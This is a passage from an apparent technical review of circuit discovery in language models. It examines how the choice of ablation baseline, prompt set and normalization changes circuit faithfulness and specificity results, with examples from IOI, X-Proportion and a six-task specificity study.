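A circuit may therefore score poorly against a "ground truth" only because the ground truth was established with a different baseline. This is a real instance of the incommensurability objection, but the researchers could resolve it because they could work out both circuits from the program, just as biologists can work out both percentages from the full table of plant heights. Trained models do not come with a program. Lindner and colleagues also warn that results from compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, which tend to store several kinds of information in the same dimensions. Resampling a positional edge in such a model could have a small effect instead of none, so whether the edge belonged to the circuit would also depend on the threshold.

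### Letting the task choose the baseline

According to Miller and colleagues, the zero-ablation circuit is correct if finding the position is part of the task, and the resample-ablation circuit is correct if it is not. They describe a similar choice for indirect object identification, where researchers must decide whether the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that the next word is a name.

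This is the reply from task-defined contrasts, which rejects the trivialization objection's premise that nothing makes one baseline the right one. On this view the two X-Proportion circuits do not conflict, because each is the correct answer to a different question.

Conmy and colleagues make the contrast part of the task, which they define as a set of prompts on which the model's predictions follow some pattern and a second set on which the task is absent. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. In the contrasting prompts, the first year ends in 01, which favours no particular completion. Someone studying how the model compares the two years has good reason to use these prompts instead of zeros, because zeros would also remove whatever makes the model predict a number at all. But by the same definition, the positional edge should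 not have been in the reference circuit for X-Proportion, because the corrupted strings have the same positions as the clean ones.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) has a similarly well-motivated contrast. It studies models that answer questions about images, using pictures of objects whose colour conflicts with what the model has learned about such objects. One prompt directs the model to the colour in the picture and the other to the colour it has learned. Because the image stays the same, exchanging activations between the two runs targets the components that determine which source of information the model uses. Exchanging the activations of a component that does the same thing under both prompts, such as one that only identifies the object, should have no effect.

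### Two counterfactuals for one prompt

Several contrasts may be equally well motivated. *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, the multiple-choice study from January 2026, uses two altered versions of each prompt, or counterfactuals. In one of its tasks, the prompt states that an object is white, asks for its colour, and lists (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. The researchers swap either the symbol of the correct option or its content with that of another option. With the first and third options, the swaps look like this:

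| Version | First option | Third option | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) white | (C) black | A |
| Symbols swapped | (C) white | (A) black | C |
| Contents swapped | (A) black | (C) white | C |

Both swaps change the answer from A to C. Swapping the symbols keeps the correct option in first place and changes only its letter, so the comparison does not detect a component that carries only the position of the correct option. Swapping the contents changes both the position and the letter.

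The researchers copied activations from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how much of the original answer's logit returned, with 1 meaning all of it. They did this at the line break after an option, where the model has just finished reading it. They also had to decide where each activation should go. It could go to the option with the same content or to the option with the same letter. The results for copying the whole activation were:

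| Counterfactual | Llama-3.2-3B, same content | Llama-3.2-3B, same letter | Qwen3-8B, same content | Qwen3-8B, same letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols swapped | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Contents swapped | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

When the symbols are swapped, the destination hardly matters in either model, so this counterfactual reveals little about whether the activation is tied to the content or the letter. When the contents are swapped instead, copying to the same content works far better in Llama, while copying to the same letter works somewhat better in Qwen. A researcher who tried only the symbol swap would have missed both the distinction between content and letter and the difference between the models.

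Other findings are the same for both counterfactuals. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the correct option from the activations, then copied only the part of the activation that the classifier uses. Copying that part had almost no effect right after the last option but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. This suggests that the signal that directly controls the answer appears at the end of the prompt.

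The classifier results also suggest why there are two reasonable contrasts. The classifiers can decode the position of the correct option as soon as the model has processed the list, but they can decode its letter only close to the answer. The researchers infer that the model first chooses an option and then finds its letter. "Answering a multiple-choice question" covers both steps, and the symbol swap changes the outcome of the second step but not the first. The researchers tested two fairly small models with one prompt format, and they caution that an intervention may fail because it changes too narrow a part of the activation.

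### What a task description leaves open

X-Proportion is a severe test of the reply because its task is an exact mathematical function and every weight of the model is known. Yet the description "output the proportion of x's so far" leaves open whether finding the position is part of the task. One researcher can argue that it must be, because "so far" has no meaning without positions, while another can argue that the positions are the same in every string and the task is to work out what differs between strings. More facts about the model would not settle this disagreement, so choosing a baseline here means choosing how to define the task.

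Moving the choice helps somewhat, because readers can judge whether a circuit should include position-finding more easily than whether zero is a sensible value for an activation. Sometimes the task also rules out an otherwise available baseline. For example, resample ablation with the string z, x, y, x, z leaves the output for y, x, z, x, w unchanged whichever edge we ablate, because the x's are in the same places. The circuit would be empty, so anyone who asks how the model computes the proportion of x's has to reject that string as a contrast.

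But if the contrast is part of a task's definition, the task fixes the baseline by definition. A researcher can then justify any baseline after the fact by redefining the task to suit it. Two researchers who use different contrasts have also, by definition, studied different tasks, so answering the trivialization objection this way means conceding much of the incommensurability objection.

Even researchers who agree on the question may choose different prompts. Many strings have x's in other places, and the size of the ablation's effect can depend on which string is used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the organizers of a circuit-finding competition dealt with this by fixing in advance which counterfactual goes with each input, for consistency. Every entrant therefore has the same baseline, though the task doesn't require the one the organizers chose.

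### Restricting baselines to natural activations

A restriction that applied to every task would leave less to the researcher's definition. An obvious one would allow only replacement activations that the model naturally produces. This would exclude enormous vectors. It would also exclude zeros on the positional edge of X-Proportion, because every position has a code and no code is all zeros. Resample ablation would then be the right choice, and the positional edge would not belong to the circuit.

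However, the code for a given position is the same in every string, so no natural activation at that position could reveal that the head uses it. The restriction would hide a real dependence, since the head cannot select the right letters without the codes. It is also unclear what counts as natural. If we fill the positional edge with activations from the same string in reverse order, the first letter receives the fifth letter's position. The model produces all of these activations, though not in this order. Each position now selects itself and the *later* letters, and the first output for y, x, z, x, w changes from 0 to 2/5, so the edge does matter.

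Even if we settle what counts as natural for each part, natural parts can combine into an unnatural whole, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex regions, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this problem. They also examined three common kinds of intervention on language models, and all three produced activations that departed from the natural ones.

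Resample ablation in X-Proportion has the same effect. When we resample the edge from the MLP block, the head receives the letters of one string with the 1s and 0s of another, a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. This does no harm because the head does not use the letters. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it does not affect the later computation, at least for claims that are not about the details of that computation.

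Their example of a harmful departure is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. They take a class B activation and add the average difference between the classes, a common way of testing what separates them. The sum becomes positive, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference. But for one of the two B inputs, only the third unit is active after the addition, so the network reaches the expected answer through a unit it never normally uses.

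Grant and colleagues then move the altered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A activations. The score drops to 0, and they conclude that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. But that nearest point is the average of the two natural A activations, so the network does not assign even the average of class A to class A. An activation that lies between natural ones can therefore still produce an unnatural result, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

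As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train their interventions to keep activations close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departure from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate. They acknowledge that a smaller departure may still activate a hidden route, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. In their view, whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support, so the researcher has to state that claim before deciding which activations are acceptable. Keeping activations close to natural ones also leaves both multiple-choice counterfactuals available.

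## The indirect-object circuit under different ablations

The program behind X-Proportion shows which circuit goes with which baseline, but researchers have no such program for GPT-2 small. They can judge its circuit for indirect object identification only by ablating parts of the model. Wang and colleagues scored that circuit at 87 per cent. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test with modest changes to the method, some scores were above 100 per cent and others were below 0. This is the strongest evidence for the incommensurability objection, because the model and the circuit were the same each time.

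### Six changes to one test

The score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does, so the ablated parts were on balance reducing the logit difference. A score below 0 means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages over ABC prompts, about seven for each template. They averaged separately at each token position, and spared the circuit's own heads only at the positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues varied these choices, along with the prompts and the arithmetic:

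| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

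In the labels for prompt order, A is the answer and B is the repeated name. "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" is a BABA prompt, and swapping the first two names makes it ABBA.

The way a circuit is defined limits some of these choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who define a circuit this way should test those edges and positions. That test, which best matches the original hypothesis, gives a median score well over 100 per cent.

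Ablating edges can also lower a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes a similar comparison on a copying task, using the share of prompts that a circuit completes correctly. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the circuit's components raised this share by up to 85 percentage points over the stricter edge-level test, which keeps only the selected edges. A reader with only a component-level score therefore cannot use a standard correction to estimate the edge-level score.

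The gap between mean and resample ablation is harder to explain away, because both took their replacements from ABC prompts and so seem to be ways of answering the same question. The gap was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated heads, but not when they ablated edges. One likely reason for such gaps is that a network is nonlinear, so its output for an average activation need not equal the average of its outputs for the individual activations.

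A resampled activation can also carry its own signal. Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it named the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used resample ablation instead, the model was never right, because each replacement activation came from a prompt about someone who plays a different sport. The circuit also scored 0 under resample ablation. They note that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

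### Seven studies and their methods

These differences matter more because researchers don't share one method; each of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues tabulated used a different one. The studies were by Wang and colleagues, on names; Conmy and colleagues, on ACDC; Vig and colleagues, on gender bias; Meng and colleagues, on factual recall; Nanda and colleagues, on athletes; Heimersheim and Janiak, on descriptions of function arguments in Python code (docstrings); and Hanna, Liu and Variengien, on comparing years.

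| Study | Parts | Unit replaced | Replacement | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Component | Clean prompt | All | Restore circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Component | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore circuit |
| Names (IOI) | Heads | Component; path during discovery | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest |
| ACDC | Heads, MLP blocks | Edge | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
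| Docstrings | Heads | Component | Clean prompt | All; specific during discovery | Restore circuit |
| Years | Heads, MLP blocks | Path | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
| Athletes | Heads, MLP blocks | Path | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Ablate the rest |

"Restore circuit" means putting the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run. "Ablate the rest" means corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run. A path is a chain of edges from input to output.

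The studies of years and athletes differ only in the positions they ablate, and the study of years differs from ACDC only in replacing paths instead of edges, so one extra experiment would link either pair. It can be hard to tell which method a published study used. Miller and colleagues list the docstring study as restoring the circuit, but in an appendix they describe it as ablating everything outside the circuit.

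### Noise and replacement names

Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that the method of corruption can change which heads look important. They corrupted the second "John" in IOI prompts, either by adding Gaussian noise to its embedding or by replacing it with "Mary". They then restored one head at a time from the clean run and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

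When the metric was the probability of the right name, replacement detected one of the three name mover heads, neither of the two duplicate token heads, and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name mover heads, one duplicate token head, and two S-inhibition heads. Every head that either method detected belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so the methods differed only in which of the circuit's heads they identified as important. On factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as the one replacement produced.

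Attention patterns support Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that noise puts the model in unnatural states. On clean prompts, the name movers directed 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. After noise was added, the two names received 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference when a name had been replaced, but only about half of it when noise had been added. These results are a reason to prefer replacement, at least for studying how the intact mechanism works.

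Even when researchers prefer replacement, their results depend on which word they replace. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every technique detected all three when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead. They recommend trying several corruptions when a prompt has more than one important word.

### Variation under a fixed kind of baseline

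Results in circuit research can vary even when the baseline stays the same. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) always take replacement activations from a corrupted version of the prompt, but they still find that circuits change when researchers draw new prompts or rephrase them, and that a circuit's score varies widely from prompt to prompt.

Wu and colleagues attribute the most extreme scores to division by small numbers. They use Hanna and colleagues' normalization of faithfulness, which divides by the change in the full model's metric between the corrupted and clean prompts. When that change is tiny, even a small error by the circuit becomes a huge percentage. In one case, the faithfulness of a circuit with 31 edges was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but adding more edges took it to about 80 away. The raw gap between circuit and model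 tended to be larger on prompts where the full model responded strongly, so they consider this variation largely harmless.

Their explanation also makes sense of the effect of averaging in the IOI re-test, where some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Suppose there are only two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 87.5 |
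| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600 |

The circuit is off by 0.5 on each prompt. Averaging the percentages gives about 344 per cent, while dividing the average logit differences, as Wang and colleagues did, gives exactly 100 per cent. Wu and colleagues prefer dividing the averages because it gives less weight to prompts where the model's response is small. But the score of 100 per cent is also misleading here, because two errors cancel. Miller and colleagues object to the IOI circuit on similar grounds. Even among the middle half of prompts, scores vary by up to 50 percentage points, which a few tiny denominators would not produce.

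Rephrasing is a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one test, they applied the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model assigned plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular verbs, but with that circuit, singular verbs received 0.22 more than plural verbs. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can have countless templates.

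They report the same dependence on templates for IOI, which would fit the different scores of ABBA and BABA prompts. The evidence for IOI is weaker, though, because even their largest circuits, with 6,000 edges (about a fifth of the model), fell short of the faithfulness they required for the other tasks.

The variation that comes from drawing new prompts from the same distribution is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Wu and colleagues changed EAP-IG's edge-scoring rule to weight each gradient in proportion to how far the activation moves at that step. Across batches of 1,000 prompts, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Some disagreement between studies is therefore estimation error, which would exist even if every study used the same baseline.

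### Converting the effect of one component

The incommensurability objection depends on what "cannot be compared" means. Take one component, one model, one prompt and one metric, and let two studies use baselines b1 and b2. Both effects start from the same clean run, which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

E_b1(c) − E_b2(c) = m(c set to b2) − m(c set to b1)

We can check the identity on component b of the toy network. Zero ablation gave an effect of 4 and an output of 6, while ablation with a baseline of −1 gave an effect of 5 and an output of 5. The identity holds, since 4 − 5 = 5 − 6 = −1.

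The right-hand side is the change in the metric when the component has the value b2 rather than b1 and everything upstream stays clean. Two laboratories that each tested one baseline have therefore jointly measured this contrast, though neither set out to. The same holds for averages, provided that both laboratories used the same prompts.

This answers the claim that the two effects are unrelated quantities. They have the same unit and the same starting point, and the difference between them can be measured. Even with the identity, however, a researcher who knows only E_b1(c) still has to run the model with b2, for each component and prompt, to find E_b2(c).

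### What percentages hide

Circuit studies usually report a normalized score rather than a raw effect. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of a baseline run, with everything mean-ablated, from both the circuit's score and the full model's, then divides the first result by the second, as Hanna and colleagues do. Suppose the full model scores 10 and the circuit scores 8. If the baseline run scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 8/10, or 80 per cent. If the baseline run scores 5, it is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Faithfulness changes with the baseline even though the outputs of the circuit and the full model stay the same.

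Normalization can reverse the ranking of two circuits. If the full model scores 10, a circuit that scores 7 with a baseline of 0 has a faithfulness of 70 per cent, while a circuit that scores 8 with a baseline of 5 has a faithfulness of only 60 per cent. Reporting the raw scores for the full model, the circuit and the baseline lets readers undo the normalization, which they can't do from the percentages alone.

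The same problem affects the 87 per cent figure for the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues calculated without subtracting a baseline run. Their circuit's logit difference was about 3.10 and the full model's was 3.56. ABC prompts mention neither John nor Mary, so if they were used as the corrupted prompts, the baseline logit difference should be near 0 and subtracting it would change little. If the corrupted prompts swapped the names instead, the baseline would be about −3.56. A circuit that still reached 3.10 would then score (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56), or 94 per cent.

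### Why whole sets are harder

The conversion identity also works for a set of components, if we treat the set as one unit and replace all of it at once. But the effect of the set does not follow from the effects of its members. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two signals, p and q, and both are 5 on the clean prompt:

| Baseline for each signal | Effect of p alone | Effect of q alone | Effect of both |
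|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two baselines disagree when both signals are ablated together, because neither signal can then substitute for the other. Ablating only one signal at a time would show perfect agreement between the baselines.

In trained models too, joint effects differ from the sum of separate ones. When Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each block separately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well two methods rank GPT-2 small's backup heads above other heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 under zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacement. A method that accounts for other ablated heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under the same four. For ranking these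 heads, the choice of what else to ablate mattered more than the choice of baseline.

A faithfulness test of the IOI circuit ablates the 118 heads outside the circuit's 26. If each ablated head can take either of two baselines, there are 2¹¹⁸ possible combinations, more than 10³⁵, and measuring the two in which every head takes the same baseline tells us little about the mixed ones. The ablations also change the inputs to the heads inside the circuit, so those heads no longer do exactly what they did in the clean run.

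*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows that the choice of ablation can make a large difference. It tests docstring circuits by replacing ablated activations with ones from corrupted prompts. When mean ablation was used instead, one circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits that withstood a change of baseline generally kept most of the model, which is consistent with circuits becoming more sensitive to the baseline as more edges are ablated.

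### Which disagreements are real

Results that look incompatible may be answers to different questions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example in which a model has to copy a variable name to the end of a Python prompt. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, but the name varies from pair to pair. A circuit found by patching from the other prompt in the pair therefore leaves out the part that copies the name, while a circuit found by mean ablation includes it.

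The strength of an intervention can also change what it tests. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, added Gaussian noise of different sizes to the embeddings of GPT-2 small and obtained different circuits. They point out that small and large disturbances test different deviations from the input. To find out whether the same edges handle both, a researcher has to test both.

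Differences of scale are easier to resolve. They include whether a study subtracts a baseline run and whether it averages before or after dividing. In these cases, studies may have the same outputs for every run of the model and still report different percentages, so the raw outputs are enough to reconcile the percentages.

Two studies contradict each other if they use the same component, baseline, metric and prompts but report effects that differ by more than sampling error would explain. Differences in the size of the ABC reference set create a milder conflict. A study that averages over seven prompts per template estimates the same mean activation as one that averages over hundreds, but the larger set normally gives a better estimate. Since scores rose with the size of the set, the original 87 per cent may be too low even by its own method.

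A contradiction also arises when someone drops the baseline from a claim. Zhang and Nanda found that head 0.10, which detects repeated names, appeared to harm performance under noise but not under replacement. These findings are compatible, but anyone who concluded from the noise experiment that the head harms the model on ordinary prompts would contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that it helps.

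Differences between lists of edges need the same care. Méloux and colleagues emphasize a circuit for comparing years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had an overlap of only 0.086 with their reference circuit, but that comparison changed both the baseline and the way of combining scores across prompts. When they changed only the baseline, from mean ablation to patching, the circuit shrank from 28 edges to 16 and the overlap was 0.571. This is 16 divided by 28, so the larger circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one. The lists don't conflict about those edges, and the other 12 may matter only relative to the mean.

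### What a study has to publish

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedures precisely. Méloux and colleagues also recommend justifying the settings, varying the intervention and reporting how much the circuit changes. For other people to convert a result, a study has to publish the following:

- the exact model, the clean prompts, and the replacement prompt or reference set for each of them;
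- the components or edges ablated, the token positions, and everything else ablated in the same run;
- the metric for each prompt in the clean run, the run with everything ablated and the run with only the circuit intact, as well as in each single-component run;
- the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately, because a logit difference alone does not reveal whether one rose or the other fell;
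- the formula for the score, including its sign, the order of averaging and the threshold for keeping an edge.

The sign matters because Méloux and colleagues subtract the clean run from the patched run, so a component that helps the model has a positive E_b(c) but a negative score in their convention.

Shared benchmarks reduce the need for conversion by fixing many of these choices. Where researchers choose their own, readers can use the published numbers to convert only between the baselines that a study tested. If the model's weights are public, as with GPT-2 small, anyone can run a missing ablation with the study's prompts and code. If the weights are private, outsiders can compare only the baselines that the developer tested.

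## Circuits for six tasks and the test of specificity

If every component mattered for every behaviour, circuits for unrelated tasks would contain much the same components, and removing one task's circuit would harm other tasks as much as its own. Researchers can check this without deciding which baseline is right, because they can use the same baseline for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran this check with six tasks and five language models. They call a circuit specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

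### Finding the circuits

Li and Subramani paired each prompt with an altered one that has a different answer:

| Task | What the model has to do | How the altered prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | Different numbers |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One changed element that reverses the answer |
| IOI | Name the indirect object | The two names change places |
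| Copying colours | Find an object's colour in a passage and choose the matching option | Options in a different order |
| ARC Easy | Answer multiple-choice science questions | Options in a different order |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder questions of the same kind | Options in a different order |

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani estimated how much each component (an attention head or MLP block) contributes to the difference between the two prompts. The top 10 per cent of components formed the circuit for that prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. They also built circuits from individual MLP neurons. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

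They made the estimates with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a signal that distributes credit backwards from the output, keeping the total credit the same from layer to layer.

### Necessity and the specificity gap

Removing a tenth of a network may harm it even if the removed part has nothing to do with the task. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a control, a random set of the same size from outside the circuit, which they matched for the mix of heads and MLP blocks. They set the activations of one set or the other to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts:

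necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

A positive score means that the circuit matters more than the random set. The other score compares circuits with each other:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a task's prompts correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80 per cent when the random control set is ablated and to 30 per cent when the circuit is ablated. Necessity is the difference between these two accuracies divided by the original accuracy, which is 50/90, or 0.56. If ablating the other tasks' circuits leaves accuracy at 32 per cent on average, the drops are 60 points for the task's own circuit and 58 for the others, so the specificity gap is 2 percentage points. Ablating the circuit therefore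 lowers accuracy on its task much more than ablating a random set does, but hardly more than ablating the other tasks' circuits does.

### Results for components and neurons

The component circuits that EAP-IG found had almost exactly this profile. The table also includes reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Reuse is a median across models and tasks, and the other figures are averages.

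| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Mostly the same components recur across a task's prompts, but ablating them harms other tasks about as much as the task itself. Neuron circuits are far more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across its prompts. The 5.4-point gap for RelP components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

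Overlap between circuits explains much of this. The EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas two random tenths of a model would have an overlap of only about 0.05. Circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 per cent of their components. In Gemma 2, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except for those of the two ARC tasks.

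The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. This undermines reading a list of components as a description of how the model does one particular task. Labeling a set of Gemma's MLP blocks "the circuit for IOI" gives no information that distinguishes IOI from Boolean logic.

### The effect of circuit size

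The gaps for components are near zero partly because these circuits contain so much of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so ablating it switches off more than 90 per cent of the MLP neurons. The neuron circuit for the same task contains about 850 MLP neurons, or 0.4 per cent of the total. In Llama-3.2-3B, the component circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks.

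A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything. If ablating each of the six circuits reduces accuracy to almost nothing, the specificity gap must be close to zero. The gaps for neuron circuits also shrink as the circuits grow. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10 per cent, the EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

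Circuit size also affects the random controls. If a circuit contains every MLP block, a control from outside it can contain only attention heads, so the two cannot match in type. A high necessity score may then mostly reflect that MLP blocks matter more than heads. In the two Gemma models, the RelP circuits contained at most half of the MLP blocks, which left enough outside the circuit for a control of matching type. Their necessity was 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for the EAP-IG circuits. RelP may have selected less important components, but the comparison is still a reason to be cautious about the EAP-IG scores.

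A random control can also mislead if the draw is unlucky. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of heads from the model Pythia 1B raised the measured score from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. The average score after removing each of eight other random sets was 8.02 per cent.

The six neuron circuits also differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for copying colours contains nearly 6,900 neurons and the one for ARC Challenge about 170. A larger circuit might do more damage to every task, which would distort the gap for any one of them. Suppose ablating task A's large circuit lowers the scores on both A and B by 60 points, while ablating task B's small circuit lowers both by 10. The gap is then 50 points for A and −50 for B, even though each circuit matters equally to both tasks, and the two gaps average to zero. The measured average gap of 29.4 points is therefore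 better evidence that neuron circuits are specific than the gap for any single task, as long as a larger circuit does roughly the same extra damage to every task.

### Three exceptional tasks

Addition is the clearest case of a specific circuit made of whole components. For each pair of circuits, Li and Subramani separated the shared components from those exclusive to one circuit, this time keeping only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of the models' accuracy on addition but only 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least about as much as the task they came from. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

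For Boolean logic, component circuits had high reuse but low necessity. Mostly the same components scored highly across prompts, yet ablating them did little more harm than ablating random ones. This is partly because some models performed poorly even before ablation. Gemma 2 2B answered 51 per cent of the new Boolean prompts correctly, when guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50. This explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, since it scored 88 per cent on the prompts used to find the circuits.

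Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged, and a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that redescribe a layer's activations as combinations of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features in the IOI circuit also left accuracy at 100 per cent. But when they ablated each prompt's own top features, the correct name became at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the features common to most IOI prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Requiring a unit to recur across prompts can therefore exclude the units that produce the answer.

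Features from the same autoencoders were used to check the choice of neurons as the smaller unit. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits had an average specificity gap of 28.3 per cent of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7 for neurons and −0.2 for components. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. Feature circuits used about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits but were not much more consistent.

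### The same test under mean ablation

Li and Subramani repeated the ablations with averages in place of zeros. They averaged over the altered prompts of the task under test, separately at each token position. The drops in accuracy correlated with those under zero ablation at 0.97 for components, 0.86 for neurons with EAP-IG, and 0.80 for neurons with RelP. The contrast between components and neurons also remained, as the table of results shows. An average would have preserved a constant, so the shared components probably do more than supply one.

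The circuits were found using a different baseline, however. EAP-IG and RelP estimate the effect of replacing activations with those from one particular altered prompt, whereas zeros and averages also remove information that the two prompts share. For example, an MLP block may help the model process a science question. The altered prompt contains the same question with its options reordered, so resample ablation would preserve much of what the block does, while zero ablation would remove all of it.

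Resample ablation might therefore reveal specificity that the other two baselines hide. Li and Subramani mentioned this option but did not test it. The omission matters because using different baselines for the search and the test can be enough to make a circuit fail, as Miller and colleagues found with compiled models.

### Shared components as general machinery

A component that matters for every task may still be worth studying. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop reusable procedures that support many behaviours, which could help them generalize to new tasks. If so, the overlap between circuits reflects how the model works.

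They looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where all six EAP-IG circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them attention heads. The MLP blocks might store knowledge or convert words into a form that later layers can use, but nobody has yet analysed these 14. The researchers did examine where the heads direct their attention at the end of a prompt:

- One head sends 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call such a head an attention sink.
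- Another sends 74 per cent to the body of the prompt, including 34 per cent to the digits in addition and 47 per cent to the names in IOI.
- The third divides its attention between the start marker and the body, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice tasks.

The second of these heads is the most interesting because it seems to perform a similar function on different material. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from 16 prompts per task and shows only where the heads attend.

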